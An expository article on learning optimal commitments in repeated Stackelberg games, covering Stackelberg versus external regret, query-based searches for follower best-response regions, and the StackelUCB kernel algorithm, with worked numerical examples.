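# Learning to move first against a responsive opponent in repeated Stackelberg games

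## Commitment, response and regret

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. Examples include a shop that posts prices before customers decide what to buy, and an airport police force whose patrols an attacker can watch before choosing a target. In a repeated Stackelberg game, the two players do this over many rounds. The leader often does not know at first what the follower wants, and so cannot predict how the follower will respond. It can only learn by trying commitments and observing the responses, and in each round it forgoes any extra payoff that a better commitment would have earned. Game theory describes a single round. Online learning, the part of computer science that studies sequential decisions under incomplete information, provides methods for learning across rounds and for measuring how much payoff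 the leader loses while learning.

Heinrich von Stackelberg described the game in his 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, with two firms that sell the same good. One firm picks its output, and the other sees this and picks its own. With linear demand and equal unit costs, the first firm produces twice as much as the second and earns an eighth more than if both had chosen at once. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2006) found that a leader with a finite list of actions, who may also randomise among them, can compute its best commitment by solving one linear program for each follower action. A linear program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and computers solve large ones quickly. Security agencies have since adopted the model. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, list police patrols at Los Angeles airport, air marshal schedules and US Coast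 Guard patrols among its uses.

### A single round

Let the leader's payoff be u(i, j) and the follower's v(i, j) when the leader plays action i and the follower plays action j. A commitment x is a probability distribution over the leader's actions, and u(x, j) and v(x, j) are the average payoffs under it. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, define a best response to x as an action j that maximises v(x, j). When several actions tie for the maximum, the usual convention is that the follower picks the one the leader likes best. Write b(x) for the resulting action. The function b is the follower's response function, and the Stackelberg value V is the largest payoff that any single commitment can then secure:

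V = max over x of u(x, b(x)).

A game with two actions per player is enough to show the value of commitment. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that the players choose at the same time. Up earns the leader 1 more than Down in either column, so a rational leader plays Up. The follower foresees this and plays Left, and the leader gets 2.

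If the leader can commit to Down instead, the follower's best response is Right and the leader gets 3, even though Down gives the leader less than Up in both columns. The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would rather play Up and get 4. A follower who suspects this will ignore a non-binding announcement and play Left.

The leader does better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability that it plays Up. The follower earns p on average from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it prefers Right when p is below 1/2 and Left when p is above 1/2. The leader earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p against Right and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p against Left. It therefore wants p as high as possible without making the follower switch to Left. At p = 1/2 the leader earns 3.5, the Stackelberg value of this game. Just above 1/2, the follower switches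 to Left and the leader's payoff falls to about 1.5.

All this depends on the follower seeing the probabilities but not the draw. If the follower saw the drawn row before choosing, the half-and-half commitment would earn the leader 2 when Up is drawn and 3 when Down is drawn, an average of 2.5. The leader would do better to commit to Down, which would always earn 3.

Commitment does not always help this much, but in a finite game with mixed commitments it never hurts the leader, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The leader can commit to its strategy from an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the follower's equilibrium actions are still best responses to it. von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved the fuller result in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash and correlated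 equilibria of the simultaneous game.

### Computing the optimal commitment

Maximising u(x, b(x)) directly is awkward, because b jumps from one action to another as x moves. Conitzer and Sandholm's method removes the jumps by treating the follower's actions one at a time. For each action j, the leader solves

maximise u(x, j) over commitments x, subject to v(x, j) ≥ v(x, k) for every other action k.

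The constraints restrict x to commitments that make j a best response, and both the objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities. The leader solves one program for each of the follower's n actions and chooses the solution with the highest payoff. In the Up/Down game, the program for Left maximises 1 + p subject to p ≥ 1/2, which gives 2 at p = 1. The program for Right maximises 3 + p subject to p ≤ 1/2, which gives 3.5 at p = 1/2, so the leader chooses the solution for Right.

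The constraints for action j define a polytope in the space of commitments on which the follower plays j. Together, the polytopes for all the actions cover the whole space. The leader's payoff is linear on each polytope, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Each corner is either a pure action of the leader's or a point on the border with another polytope, where the follower is indifferent. An optimal commitment that randomises therefore tends to leave the follower indifferent between actions.

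The leader can earn exactly 3.5 only if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. If the follower broke the tie at p = 1/2 against the leader, that commitment would earn 1.5. The leader could still get as close to 3.5 as it liked by choosing p slightly below 1/2. For example, p = 0.49 makes the follower strictly prefer Right and earns the leader 3.49. As Bulinski and colleagues recount, von Stengel and Zamir had shown that in almost all games, the best payoff the leader can approach when ties are broken against it equals the best it can reach when they are broken in its favor.

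Bulinski and colleagues call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that leaves the leader worse off. They show that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the optimal commitment is, with probability one, unique and either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. They also bound the chance that the leader loses only a little when the follower switches to the other best response. With the follower's payoffs fixed and the leader's drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and this loss is at most Δ is of order Δ/W for large W.

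In the Up/Down game the drop is 2. A leader that undershoots p = 1/2 by 0.01 loses 0.01, while one that overshoots by the same amount loses 1.99. A leader that knows the follower's payoffs can set p just below the threshold, but one that has to learn the threshold will sometimes exceed it, and those rounds account for most of the loss from learning in this game.

### The repeated game

Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, write out the repeated game in a form that fits most of the literature. A type is a label that fixes the follower's payoffs, and hence its response function. In each round t, from 1 to T:

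1. The leader commits to a mixed strategy xₜ.
2. A follower of type θₜ observes xₜ and plays a best response to it.
3. The leader observes the follower's action and, under the more generous of two feedback rules, the follower's type as well.
4. The leader draws an action from xₜ, and both players collect their payoffs.

The leader knows its own payoffs and both players' lists of actions. It may also know the follower's payoffs for each type, but in Bollini and colleagues' version it knows neither these nor how often each type occurs. The follower needs to know only its own payoffs and the current commitment. To an uninformed leader, the follower is a black box that takes in a commitment and returns an action, which is how Bacchiocchi and colleagues model it. The leader's opponent model consists of its assumptions about how the follower chooses actions and its current estimate of how the follower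 will respond.

The two rules in step 3 are called type feedback, where the leader sees both type and action, and action feedback, where it sees only the action. The difference matters whenever types vary. For example, a defender learns more from an attack on the north gate if the attacker's identity is also known. The leader may also observe the action imprecisely. *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of wildlife rangers who know only roughly where poachers have struck, and its model of the response includes observation noise.

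In the simplest case, the type stays the same from round to round. It may also be drawn afresh each round from a fixed probability distribution, as in Bollini and colleagues' model, or chosen by an adversary. In Sessa and colleagues' model, the adversary chooses the next type after seeing all the leader's past actions and the probabilities from which the leader draws its current action, but not the action drawn.

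The follower is usually assumed to be myopic, meaning that it maximises its payoff in the current round and ignores later ones. Personnat and colleagues, who study several followers at once in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), call this assumption consistent with the literature and defend it for online platforms and security games, where followers plausibly care about the immediate gain. The assumption is also convenient, because it makes the follower's response to xₜ depend only on xₜ and θₜ. The response of a follower who remembers earlier rounds or looks ahead depends on more than these two.

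### Two kinds of regret

A learning leader will do worse than a fully informed one, and regret measures by how much. The measure needs a benchmark, and two natural benchmarks give very different verdicts. Write bₜ(x) for the action that the follower of round t would play against commitment x. External regret is

R_ext(T) = max over x of Σₜ u(x, bₜ(xₜ)) − Σₜ u(xₜ, bₜ(xₜ)),

and Stackelberg regret is

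R_Stack(T) = max over x of Σₜ u(x, bₜ(x)) − Σₜ u(xₜ, bₜ(xₜ)).

The formulas differ only in how they treat the follower's moves. External regret evaluates the best fixed strategy against the moves the follower actually made, while Stackelberg regret evaluates it against the moves the follower would have made in response to it. If the follower is a single, unchanging best responder, the first sum in the second formula is T times V. Dong and colleagues formally defined Stackelberg regret in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017).

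In the Up/Down game, Up earns the leader 1 more than Down in either column, so Up is the best fixed strategy against any sequence of follower moves. Committing to Up with probability p therefore has external regret 1 − p per round. Stackelberg regret per round is 3.5 minus the leader's payoff.

| Commitment in every round | Follower plays | Leader earns | External regret per round | Stackelberg regret per round |
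|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Up (p = 1) | Left | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| p = 0.6 | Left | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| p = 0.5 | Right | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| p = 0.4 | Right | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Always Down (p = 0) | Right | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best commitment earns the leader 3.5 per round but has external regret of 0.5 per round, while always playing Up earns only 2 and has no external regret. External regret is misleading here because it compares the 3.5 with 4, the payoff of Up against Right. The leader could not have earned 4 for long, since the follower plays Right only while the leader plays Up at most half the time.

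The leader also cannot keep both external regret and Stackelberg regret low by varying its commitment over time. Every round with p at or below 1/2 adds at least 0.5 to external regret, and every round with p above 1/2 adds at least 1.5 to Stackelberg regret, so at least one of the two totals grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

In *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) found the same conflict in a more practical setting, a spam filter facing senders who alter their emails to get past it. In their example, once senders have adapted to the filter in use, the first of two filters misclassifies 20% of emails and the second 25%, so the first is the better commitment. But the second would misclassify only 5% of the emails adapted to the first. An operator who keeps using the first filter therefore has an external regret of 0.15 per round. The only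 way to eliminate external regret is to settle on the second filter, which gives a Stackelberg regret of 0.05 per round.

Low external regret and low Stackelberg regret do not always conflict. Chen and colleagues also look at games in which the follower's response to each commitment is the worst one for the leader, as in zero-sum games. In these games, Stackelberg regret is never larger than external regret, so an algorithm that controls external regret controls both. If the response is always the best one for the leader, Stackelberg regret is never smaller than external regret, so low external regret does not guarantee low Stackelberg regret. The Up/Down game belongs to neither family because the follower's response is the worst one for the leader when the leader commits to Up and the best one when the leader commits to Down.

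### No-regret algorithms and what a bound guarantees

An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret, R(T)/T, tends to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Total regret can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than T. "No-regret" usually refers to external regret, but papers on Stackelberg games often use it for vanishing Stackelberg regret too, as Sessa and colleagues do.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, traces algorithms with low external regret to James Hannan's work of 1957, and the best-known method, exponential weights, to papers by Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997). Exponential weights keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far. It divides each total by the largest possible payoff h, then plays each action with probability proportional to (1 + ε) raised to the result. The learning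 rate ε controls how quickly the algorithm shifts towards actions that would have earned more. With k actions, T rounds and ε = √(ln k / T), its expected external regret is at most 2h√(T ln k) for any sequence of payoffs.

If the leader of the Up/Down game uses this algorithm, it ignores how the follower responds to its commitments. The algorithm starts with equal weights, so in round 1 the leader commits to p = 1/2, which happens to be the optimal commitment, and earns 3.5. Up would have earned 1 more than Down, as it always does, so in round 2 the algorithm raises p slightly above 1/2. The follower switches to Left, and the leader's payoff falls to about 1.5. After that, p climbs towards 1 and the payoff towards 2, and p never returns to 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds the bound caps the algorithm's external regret at about 670, or 0.067 per round. But the bound does not limit Stackelberg regret,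 which is the relevant quantity here and is at least 14,998.

A leader that faces responsive followers therefore needs bounds on Stackelberg regret, and many of the good ones grow like the square root of T, the number of rounds. Bollini and colleagues prove such a bound, up to logarithmic factors, for a leader with type feedback who knows none of the followers' payoffs in advance. If the bound is C√T for a constant C, average regret is at most C/√T. Halving this bound on the average takes four times as many rounds, and bringing it down to a tolerance δ takes (C/δ)² rounds. With C = 1, total regret is at most 10 over 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

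The √T rate comes from the number of samples the leader needs. Estimating how often something happens to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations. A leader that spends that many rounds on commitments within about ε of the best loses about 1/ε over those rounds. If it then halves ε and starts again, the next stage is four times as long and loses twice as much, so after several stages the last one accounts for about half the total loss. By round T the leader has brought ε down to about 1/√T, and its total loss is about √T.

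The constant in a regret bound matters as much as the rate. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T, so a bound of C√T is no improvement on this trivial limit until T exceeds C². If C is 1,000, that takes a million rounds. In Stackelberg games the constants can be very large. Bollini and colleagues' bound is polynomial in the size of the game only when the number of leader actions is fixed, and they cite a result of Peng and colleagues (2019) that growth exponential in the number of leader actions is unavoidable even with a single follower type.

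How much a regret bound tells us also depends on its benchmark. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (Abdelraouf and Shamma, 2026) points out that a no-regret guarantee sets a lower bound on the average payoff without determining its value, and that two no-regret algorithms can earn different averages in the same environment. Stackelberg regret against one unchanging, myopic best responder is more informative, because the leader's expected payoff in any round is at most V. If the leader's Stackelberg regret per round tends to zero, its average payoff must therefore tend to V. When the follower's type changes, or the follower is itself a learning algorithm, the leader may be able to do better than the best fixed commitment.

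## Finding the follower's response regions by trial commitments

The simplest follower to learn about is a single myopic one with fixed payoffs who always plays an exact best response. This follower always answers a given commitment with the same action, so the leader never has to repeat a trial. Papers on this problem call each trial a query and count how many the leader needs to find an optimal commitment. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) gave the first method. It assumes that the follower is myopic, or that a new one with the same payoffs arrives each round, to rule out a follower who misleads the leader on purpose.

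### Searching for one threshold

In the Up/Down game, a commitment is a single number p, the probability of Up. Suppose the leader knows its own payoffs but not the follower's. It tries p = 0 and sees the follower play Right, then tries p = 1 and sees Left. The difference between the follower's payoffs from Left and Right is linear in p, so the response switches exactly once, at a threshold between 0 and 1. The leader can find this threshold by binary search, repeatedly trying the midpoint of the interval that must contain it and keeping the half consistent with the follower's response.

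| p tried | Follower plays | Threshold lies between | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Left | 0 and 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | Right | 0.5 and 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Left | 0.5 and 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.625 | Left | 0.5 and 0.625 | 1.875 |
| 0.5625 | Left | 0.5 and 0.5625 | 1.9375 |

The leader happens to hit the optimum on its third try, but it cannot know this until it has ruled out higher values.

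Each midpoint query halves the interval, so about log₂ T of them locate the threshold to within 1/T. The leader then commits to the lower end of the interval for the remaining rounds. The follower responds to that commitment with Right, and it lies at most 1/T below the threshold, so the leader loses at most 1/T per round, or 1 in total. For any threshold, a query above it loses at most 2 and a query below it at most 1, so total regret is at most 2 log₂ T plus a small constant. With T = 10,000, the two end queries and 14 midpoint queries lose about 27.5 altogether, whereas exponential weights lost at least 14,998 in the same game.

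Binary search treats overshooting and undershooting alike, although overshooting does far more harm here. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) discuss the same asymmetry in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, for a seller facing a buyer with a fixed, unknown valuation. The seller loses a little revenue by pricing slightly too low, but loses the sale by pricing slightly too high. Binary search gives the seller regret of order log T, which Haghtalab and colleagues note Kleinberg and Leighton (2003) had reduced to order log log T.

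The leader can make the same saving in the Up/Down game. When the interval has length Δ, the leader raises p from the lower end in steps of Δ² until the follower switches to Left. The leader loses at most Δ on each step where the follower still plays Right, and there are at most about 1/Δ such steps, so one pass loses roughly 1, plus at most 2 for the single overshoot. Each pass shrinks the interval from Δ to Δ², which doubles the number of correct digits. Over 10,000 rounds, this reduces the total loss from 27.5 to about 9.7.

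A leader that knows how finely the follower's payoffs are specified can find the threshold exactly. If the payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the threshold is a fraction with a denominator of at most 20, and two different fractions of this kind differ by at least 1/380. After nine midpoint queries, the interval is 1/512 long and contains only one such fraction, which must be the threshold. The leader loses nothing in later rounds.

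### From thresholds to hyperplanes

With m actions, the leader's commitments fill a simplex of m − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle when m = 3. The follower is indifferent between actions j and k at the commitments x where

Σᵢ xᵢ (v(i, j) − v(i, k)) = 0.

This equation defines a hyperplane, and the follower prefers j to k on one side of it. The hyperplanes between j and the other actions bound the polytope on which j is a best response, called its best-response region. Once the leader knows all the regions, it can solve the same linear programs as a fully informed leader without knowing the follower's payoffs. It could not learn those payoffs anyway, since doubling them all, or adding a constant to one row, leaves every response unchanged.

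Letchford and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the leader chooses Up, Middle or Down and the follower chooses Left, Centre or Right. The follower earns 1 if the choices are Up and Left, Middle and Centre, or Down and Right, and 0 otherwise. It therefore plays the column paired with the leader's most probable row, which splits the triangle of possible commitments into three regions that meet at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The leader earns 4 when it plays Middle and the follower plays Left, and at most 1 in any other cell. Its best commitment is (0.5, 0.5, 0), on the border between the Left and Centre regions, which earns it 2.

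A leader that does not know the regions can find them as follows.

1. It tries random commitments until it has a point in the region of every follower action whose region is not too small.
2. For each of these actions it keeps an upper estimate of the region, which is the set of commitments that the borders found so far do not exclude. At the start this is the whole simplex.
3. It picks two actions whose upper estimates overlap and queries a point inside the overlap. The response can match at most one of the two. Calling an unmatched action j, the leader runs a binary search between the new point and a known point of j's region, which leads to a point on a border of that region.
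4. It works out the whole hyperplane through this point and trims the upper estimates.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no upper estimates overlap, and then solves the linear programs.

The query in step 3 is needed because a third region may lie between the points the leader already has in the two regions, so a search between those points could mithe border the leader is looking for. Suppose the leader has found the Left–Centre and Centre–Right borders but not the Left–Right border. It knows that (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) draws Left and (0.05, 0.45, 0.5) draws Right. The midpoint draws Centre, so a search between these two points can only end at a border the leader already has.

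The upper estimates of Left and Right overlap where Middle is the least likely row. The point (0.45, 0.15, 0.4) lies in this overlap, and the follower responds to it with Left. A search along the segment from this point to the known Right point ends at (0.41, 0.18, 0.41), on the missing border. This works in general because both ends of the segment lie in the upper estimate of j's region (here, Right's). That estimate is convex, so the segment crosses none of the region's known borders, and any border the search finds must be new.

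For step 4, the leader needs m − 1 independent points on the hyperplane, because the equation has m coefficients and only their ratios matter. It places a tiny, randomly oriented simplex around the point it has found. If the simplex is small enough, its corners fall into just two regions. The leader runs a binary search between pairs of corners that draw different responses, and each search gives another point on the border. In the example, (0.41, 0.18, 0.41) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) are enough to identify the border as the line where Up and Down are equally likely.

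If the payoffs are specified to L bits of precision, each binary search takes on the order of L queries, and finding each hyperplane takes on the order of mL. With n follower actions there are at most n(n − 1)/2 hyperplanes, so finding them all takes on the order of mn²L queries. The random trials in step 1 add on the order of (n log n)/s queries, where s is the smallest region's share of the simplex.

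### Small regions

The term with s can be much larger than the others. If a follower action is a best response only for p between 0.5 and 0.5 + 2⁻²⁰, random trials need about a million attempts to land in that range, even though the leader has only two actions. Letchford and colleagues exclude regions below a chosen size, on the grounds that solutions inside them are arguably too unstable. This is reasonable for a leader that cannot control its probabilities precisely, but it may exclude the best payoff in the game.

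*Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) avoids random trials in security games, where the leader is a defender who spreads guards over n targets and the follower attacks one of them. The number of pure strategies is a problem because it grows quickly. Ten guards who can each protect one of two targets of their own can be deployed in 1,024 ways, and each further guard doubles that number. But the attacker cares only about the probability that each target is protected, so the defender can search over those 20 probabilities instead.

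For each target, the coverage probabilities that lead the attacker to choose it form a convex region. The defender can test whether a point belongs to the region by committing to it and seeing which target the attacker picks. Blum and colleagues use a method by Kalai and Vempala that maximises a linear function over a convex set using only yes-or-no membership tests, provided it starts well inside the set. To find starting points, they optimise over the targets attacked so far, within a slightly shrunken copy of the space, while giving every other target minimal coverage. If the attacker then picks a new target, the defender has a point in a new region. Otherwise, the optimum lies in a region the defender already knows.

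The search takes on the order of n^6.5 (log(n/(εδ)) + L) queries to get within ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ. It requires every non-empty region to contain a ball of radius 2⁻ᴸ, but the number of queries grows linearly with L, not with 2ᴸ. An approximate search needs some condition of this kind. If an attacker chose the one harmless target only under a single exact set of probabilities, no finite number of trials could guarantee a result close to the optimum.

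Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, returned to general games and looked for small regions at the corners of larger ones. For each region, their algorithm keeps both an upper estimate and a lower estimate, which is the convex hull of all points known to belong to the region. Once the upper estimates of the discovered actions no longer overlap, the leader queries their corners. If every corner of the upper estimate for action j belongs to j's region, so does the whole upper estimate, and the two estimates coincide. If an undiscovered action is the best response anywhere in the interior of that upper estimate, at least one corner draws a response other than j. The search stops when the lower estimates cover the simplex.

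In the three-action game, suppose the leader has seen the follower play only Left and Centre and knows the border between their regions. The upper estimate for Left has corners at Up, at Down and at the even mix of Up and Middle. When the leader queries Down, the follower plays Right, which reveals the missing action.

The search takes order mn²L queries plus one for each corner. There are at most n·C(m + n, m) corners, where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. If either m or n is fixed, this bound is polynomial in the other. With 3 leader actions and 10 follower actions, C(m + n, m) is 286, but with 10 of each it is 184,756.

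Peng and colleagues also proved that exponential growth in the number of queries is unavoidable when both players have many actions. In their construction, the leader has m actions and the follower has m + 2. One of the follower's actions is very valuable to the leader, but it is a best response only in a tiny region, if anywhere. That region lies close to a commitment that splits the probability evenly over half of the leader's actions, and the leader does not know which half. The candidate regions do not overlap, and a query outside the right one does not show where it is, so each query rules out at most one candidate. There are 184,756 candidates when m = 20 and about 138 billion when m = 40. The leader must find the right region even to make an approximately optimal commitment.

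Security games avoid this because their structure leaves only one corner of each region to check. Peng and colleagues' method for these games takes on the order of n³L trial commitments. For ten targets, n³ is 1,000, while n^6.5 is more than 3 million. Haghtalab and colleagues have since found a faster search that also works against forward-looking attackers.

### Ties, degenerate games and numerical precision

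Bacchiocchi and colleagues examined what Peng and colleagues' guarantee takes for granted, and identified four assumptions:

- Every best-response region is either empty or has volume of at least 2⁻ⁿᴸ.
- When the follower is indifferent, it breaks the tie in whichever way the algorithm needs.
- No m + 1 of the separating hyperplanes and the simplex's own faces meet at one point.
- No two separating hyperplanes coincide.

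The assumption about ties is the hardest to defend, because it gives the leader some control over the follower. The algorithm can fail even when all four assumptions hold. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct a game in which a binary search ends exactly at a corner of the simplex, where there is no room for the tiny simplex that the next step requires.

Their algorithm needs none of the four assumptions, only the usual rule that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. It completes one region at a time. The leader draws a random commitment from the part of the simplex that no completed region covers, and the follower's response, action j, determines which region to work on next. Small regions are eventually found because only they remain to draw from. The upper estimate of j's region starts as the whole simplex. The leader checks the estimate's corners and adds a border whenever a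 corner lies outside j's region. The region is complete when every corner belongs to it, and the search ends when the completed regions cover the simplex. The leader can skip regions with no volume, since some optimal commitment always lies at a corner of a region that has volume.

At a corner the follower is often indifferent, and may play another action even though j is also a best response. The leader therefore queries a point just inside the corner, on the line towards a known interior point of j's region. Bacchiocchi and colleagues calculate how close this point must be for the result to hold at the corner too. They also randomise the segments for the binary searches, so that with high probability a segment misses the points where several borders meet.

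Peng and colleagues count order L queries per binary search, but with random points the number also depends on how many digits it takes to write down the ends of the segment. Bacchiocchi and colleagues demonstrate this with the follower payoffs of the three-action game above, up to relabelling. Let one end be (1/3 − η, 1/3 + η, 1/3), where the follower plays Centre, and the other (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), where it plays Left. The response changes from Centre to Right about 3.3η of the way along the segment, and from Right to Left at about 10η. To find the border of Centre's region, the search has to halve the segment until it gets that close to the start, which takes about log₂(1/η) queries. If η is 2 to the power −2ᴸ, that is about 2ᴸ queries, or roughly a million for L = 20.

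A uniformly random point lands that close to the centre of the triangle with a probability of order η², so this would almost never happen in practice. It does show that the count of order L cannot hold for every draw, and that a proof has to limit the precision of the points. Bacchiocchi and colleagues draw them from a finite grid. A finer grid makes it less likely that a point falls on an awkward hyperplane and stalls the algorithm, but it also lengthens the binary searches. With probability at least 1 − ζ their algorithm finds an exactly optimal commitment within

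n² (m⁷ L log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m))

queries, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Dropping the assumptions has a price, at least in the bound, where the factor m in the cost of the binary searches becomes m⁷.

### What the search costs in regret

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a search of N queries adds at most N to the leader's regret, and playing an exactly optimal commitment afterwards adds none. The search may fail with probability ζ, in which case regret can reach T. Setting ζ = 1/T limits the contribution of failure to expected regret to at most 1 and multiplies the first term of the bound by log T. Regret therefore grows logarithmically in T, as in the Up/Down game, but the bound is useful only once T exceeds a number that contains C(m + n, m). Bollini and colleagues adapt this search for followers with several unknown types, where the leader must also estimate how common each type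 is.

Every query is also a round of real play. Letchford and colleagues concede that the losses during learning may be too high in security applications, but think they are more manageable in electronic commerce. Blum and colleagues consider the approach questionable against terrorists but reasonable for routine operations against smugglers.

The search also relies on exact responses, because a single mistaken one can send a binary search into the wrong half of the interval, and the searches described here never recheck earlier responses. The search works poorly against a follower who responds to the leader's average past play instead of its current commitment. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, point out that querying two distant commitments then takes many rounds, because the leader has to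 shift the whole average. After 1,000 rounds at p = 0.2, for example, the leader would have to play Up for another 1,000 rounds to see the response to p = 0.6.

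## Predicting the response with a statistical opponent model

The searches in the previous section use only geometry to predict responses to untried commitments. If two commitments draw the same action, so does every commitment between them. This inference no longer holds when the leader's observations of the responses are noisy. A statistical opponent model treats each observed response as a noisy sample of an unknown function and estimates that function. It assumes that similar commitments draw similar responses, which lets it predict responses to untried commitments. Sessa and colleagues based their algorithm StackelUCB on this assumption. Their leader knows none of the followers' payoffs, and an adversary picks a new follower type each round.

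In their model, the leader has a finite list X of commitments. Type θ responds to commitment x with a number y = b(x, θ), such as a level of traffic congestion. If the response has several numbers, such as the two coordinates of a poaching site, the leader fits a separate model to each. The leader knows its own payoff u(x, y), which lies between 0 and 1, and learns the type after each round. This type feedback matters because Bollini and colleagues proved that under action feedback, a leader who does not initially know the followers' payoffs cannot achieve no-regret, even when a fixed distribution generates the types.

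### Kernels and the norm bound

A kernel k(z, z′) is a function that gives the similarity of two situations, where a situation z is a commitment paired with a type. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

in which the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If a commitment is a single number and ℓ = 0.2, the commitments 0.5 and 0.6 have a similarity of 0.88, while 0.5 and 0.9 have a similarity of only 0.14.

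Each kernel k defines a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums of similarity curves k(·, zᵢ) and the limits of such sums. A function's norm in this family measures how large and how rough it is. A function that changes sharply between two similar situations needs large weights of opposite sign, so it has a large norm. StackelUCB requires the true response function to belong to the family and to have a norm of at most B, which the leader must know in advance. The choice of kernel is therefore a substantive assumption about the response function. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) explains that the squared exponential family contains only infinitely differentiable functions. The Matérn kernels allow rougher ones, and their parameter ν controls how rough.

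The leader estimates the response function by kernel ridge regression, which looks for a function that fits the data closely and also has a small norm. A parameter λ sets the balance between the two aims. After t observations, the estimate and its uncertainty at situation z are

μₜ(z) = kₜ(z)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ,

σₜ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₜ(z)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(z).

Here yₜ is the vector of observed responses, kₜ(z) is the vector of similarities between z and the situations observed so far, and Kₜ is the matrix of similarities among those situations. The estimate is a weighted sum of past responses. The uncertainty depends on which situations the leader has observed, but not on the responses it saw in them.

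Suppose the leader uses λ = 1 and the kernel above, and has tried commitment 0.5 nine times against one type, whose average response was 0.8.

| Commitment | Similarity to 0.5 | Estimate μ | Uncertainty σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The leader has a usable prediction at 0.6, even though it has never tried that value. At 0.9 it has almost no information, so the estimate falls back towards the default of zero. Further trials at 0.5 could bring the uncertainty there arbitrarily close to zero, but they would never bring the uncertainty at 0.6 below 0.47.

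Kanagawa and colleagues interpret these formulas in two ways. In the first, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, after conditioning on the data. In the second, which involves no probability, σ is the largest possible error in the estimate at z when the observations are noiseless and the function's norm is 1. For a function of norm B, the largest error is Bσ, so B reappears below in the width of the confidence band.

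### One round of StackelUCB

The leader keeps a weight for each commitment in its list, and all the weights start out equal. In round t:

1. The leader draws a commitment xₜ with probability proportional to its weight. The follower observes xₜ and responds.
2. The leader observes the type θₜ and the noisy response yₜ.
3. For every commitment x in the list, the leader uses the data from earlier rounds to form a confidence band for the response that θₜ would have given to x. The band runs from μ − βₜσ to μ + βₜσ.
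4. It computes the optimistic payoff ũₜ(x), which is the highest value of u(x, y) for any y in the band.
5. It multiplies the weight of each x by exp(η ũₜ(x)), where η is a learning rate.
6. It adds xₜ, θₜ and yₜ to the data and recomputes μ and σ.

The random draw in step 1 protects the leader because the adversary cannot foresee its outcome. This draw is separate from any randomness within a commitment, since the follower sees which commitment was drawn.

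Step 5 is exponential weights with different inputs. In the Up/Down game, exponential weights drove the leader to Up because it credited Up with what Up would have earned against the follower's actual move. StackelUCB instead credits each commitment with an optimistic estimate of what it would have earned against the follower's response to that commitment. Low external regret on payoffs of this kind is low Stackelberg regret.

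The opponent model also estimates feedback that the learner doesn't observe. Hedge, the standard version of exponential weights, needs the payoff that every action would have earned. The EXP3 variant needs only the payoff of the action played, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of √|X|, which is 6.4 for 41 commitments. StackelUCB observes one response per round, as EXP3 would, and uses the model to estimate the responses to the other commitments.

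### The regret bound

With λ = 1 and noise of standard deviation at most s (more precisely, noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that deviation), the theory sets the width of the band to

βₜ = B + s√(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + Kₜ)).

The band then contains the true response for every commitment, type and round at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let L bound how fast the leader's payoff can change with the response. Sessa and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, Stackelberg regret satisfies

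R(T) ≤ √(½T ln|X|) + √(½T ln(1/δ)) + 4Lβ_T√(Tγ_T).

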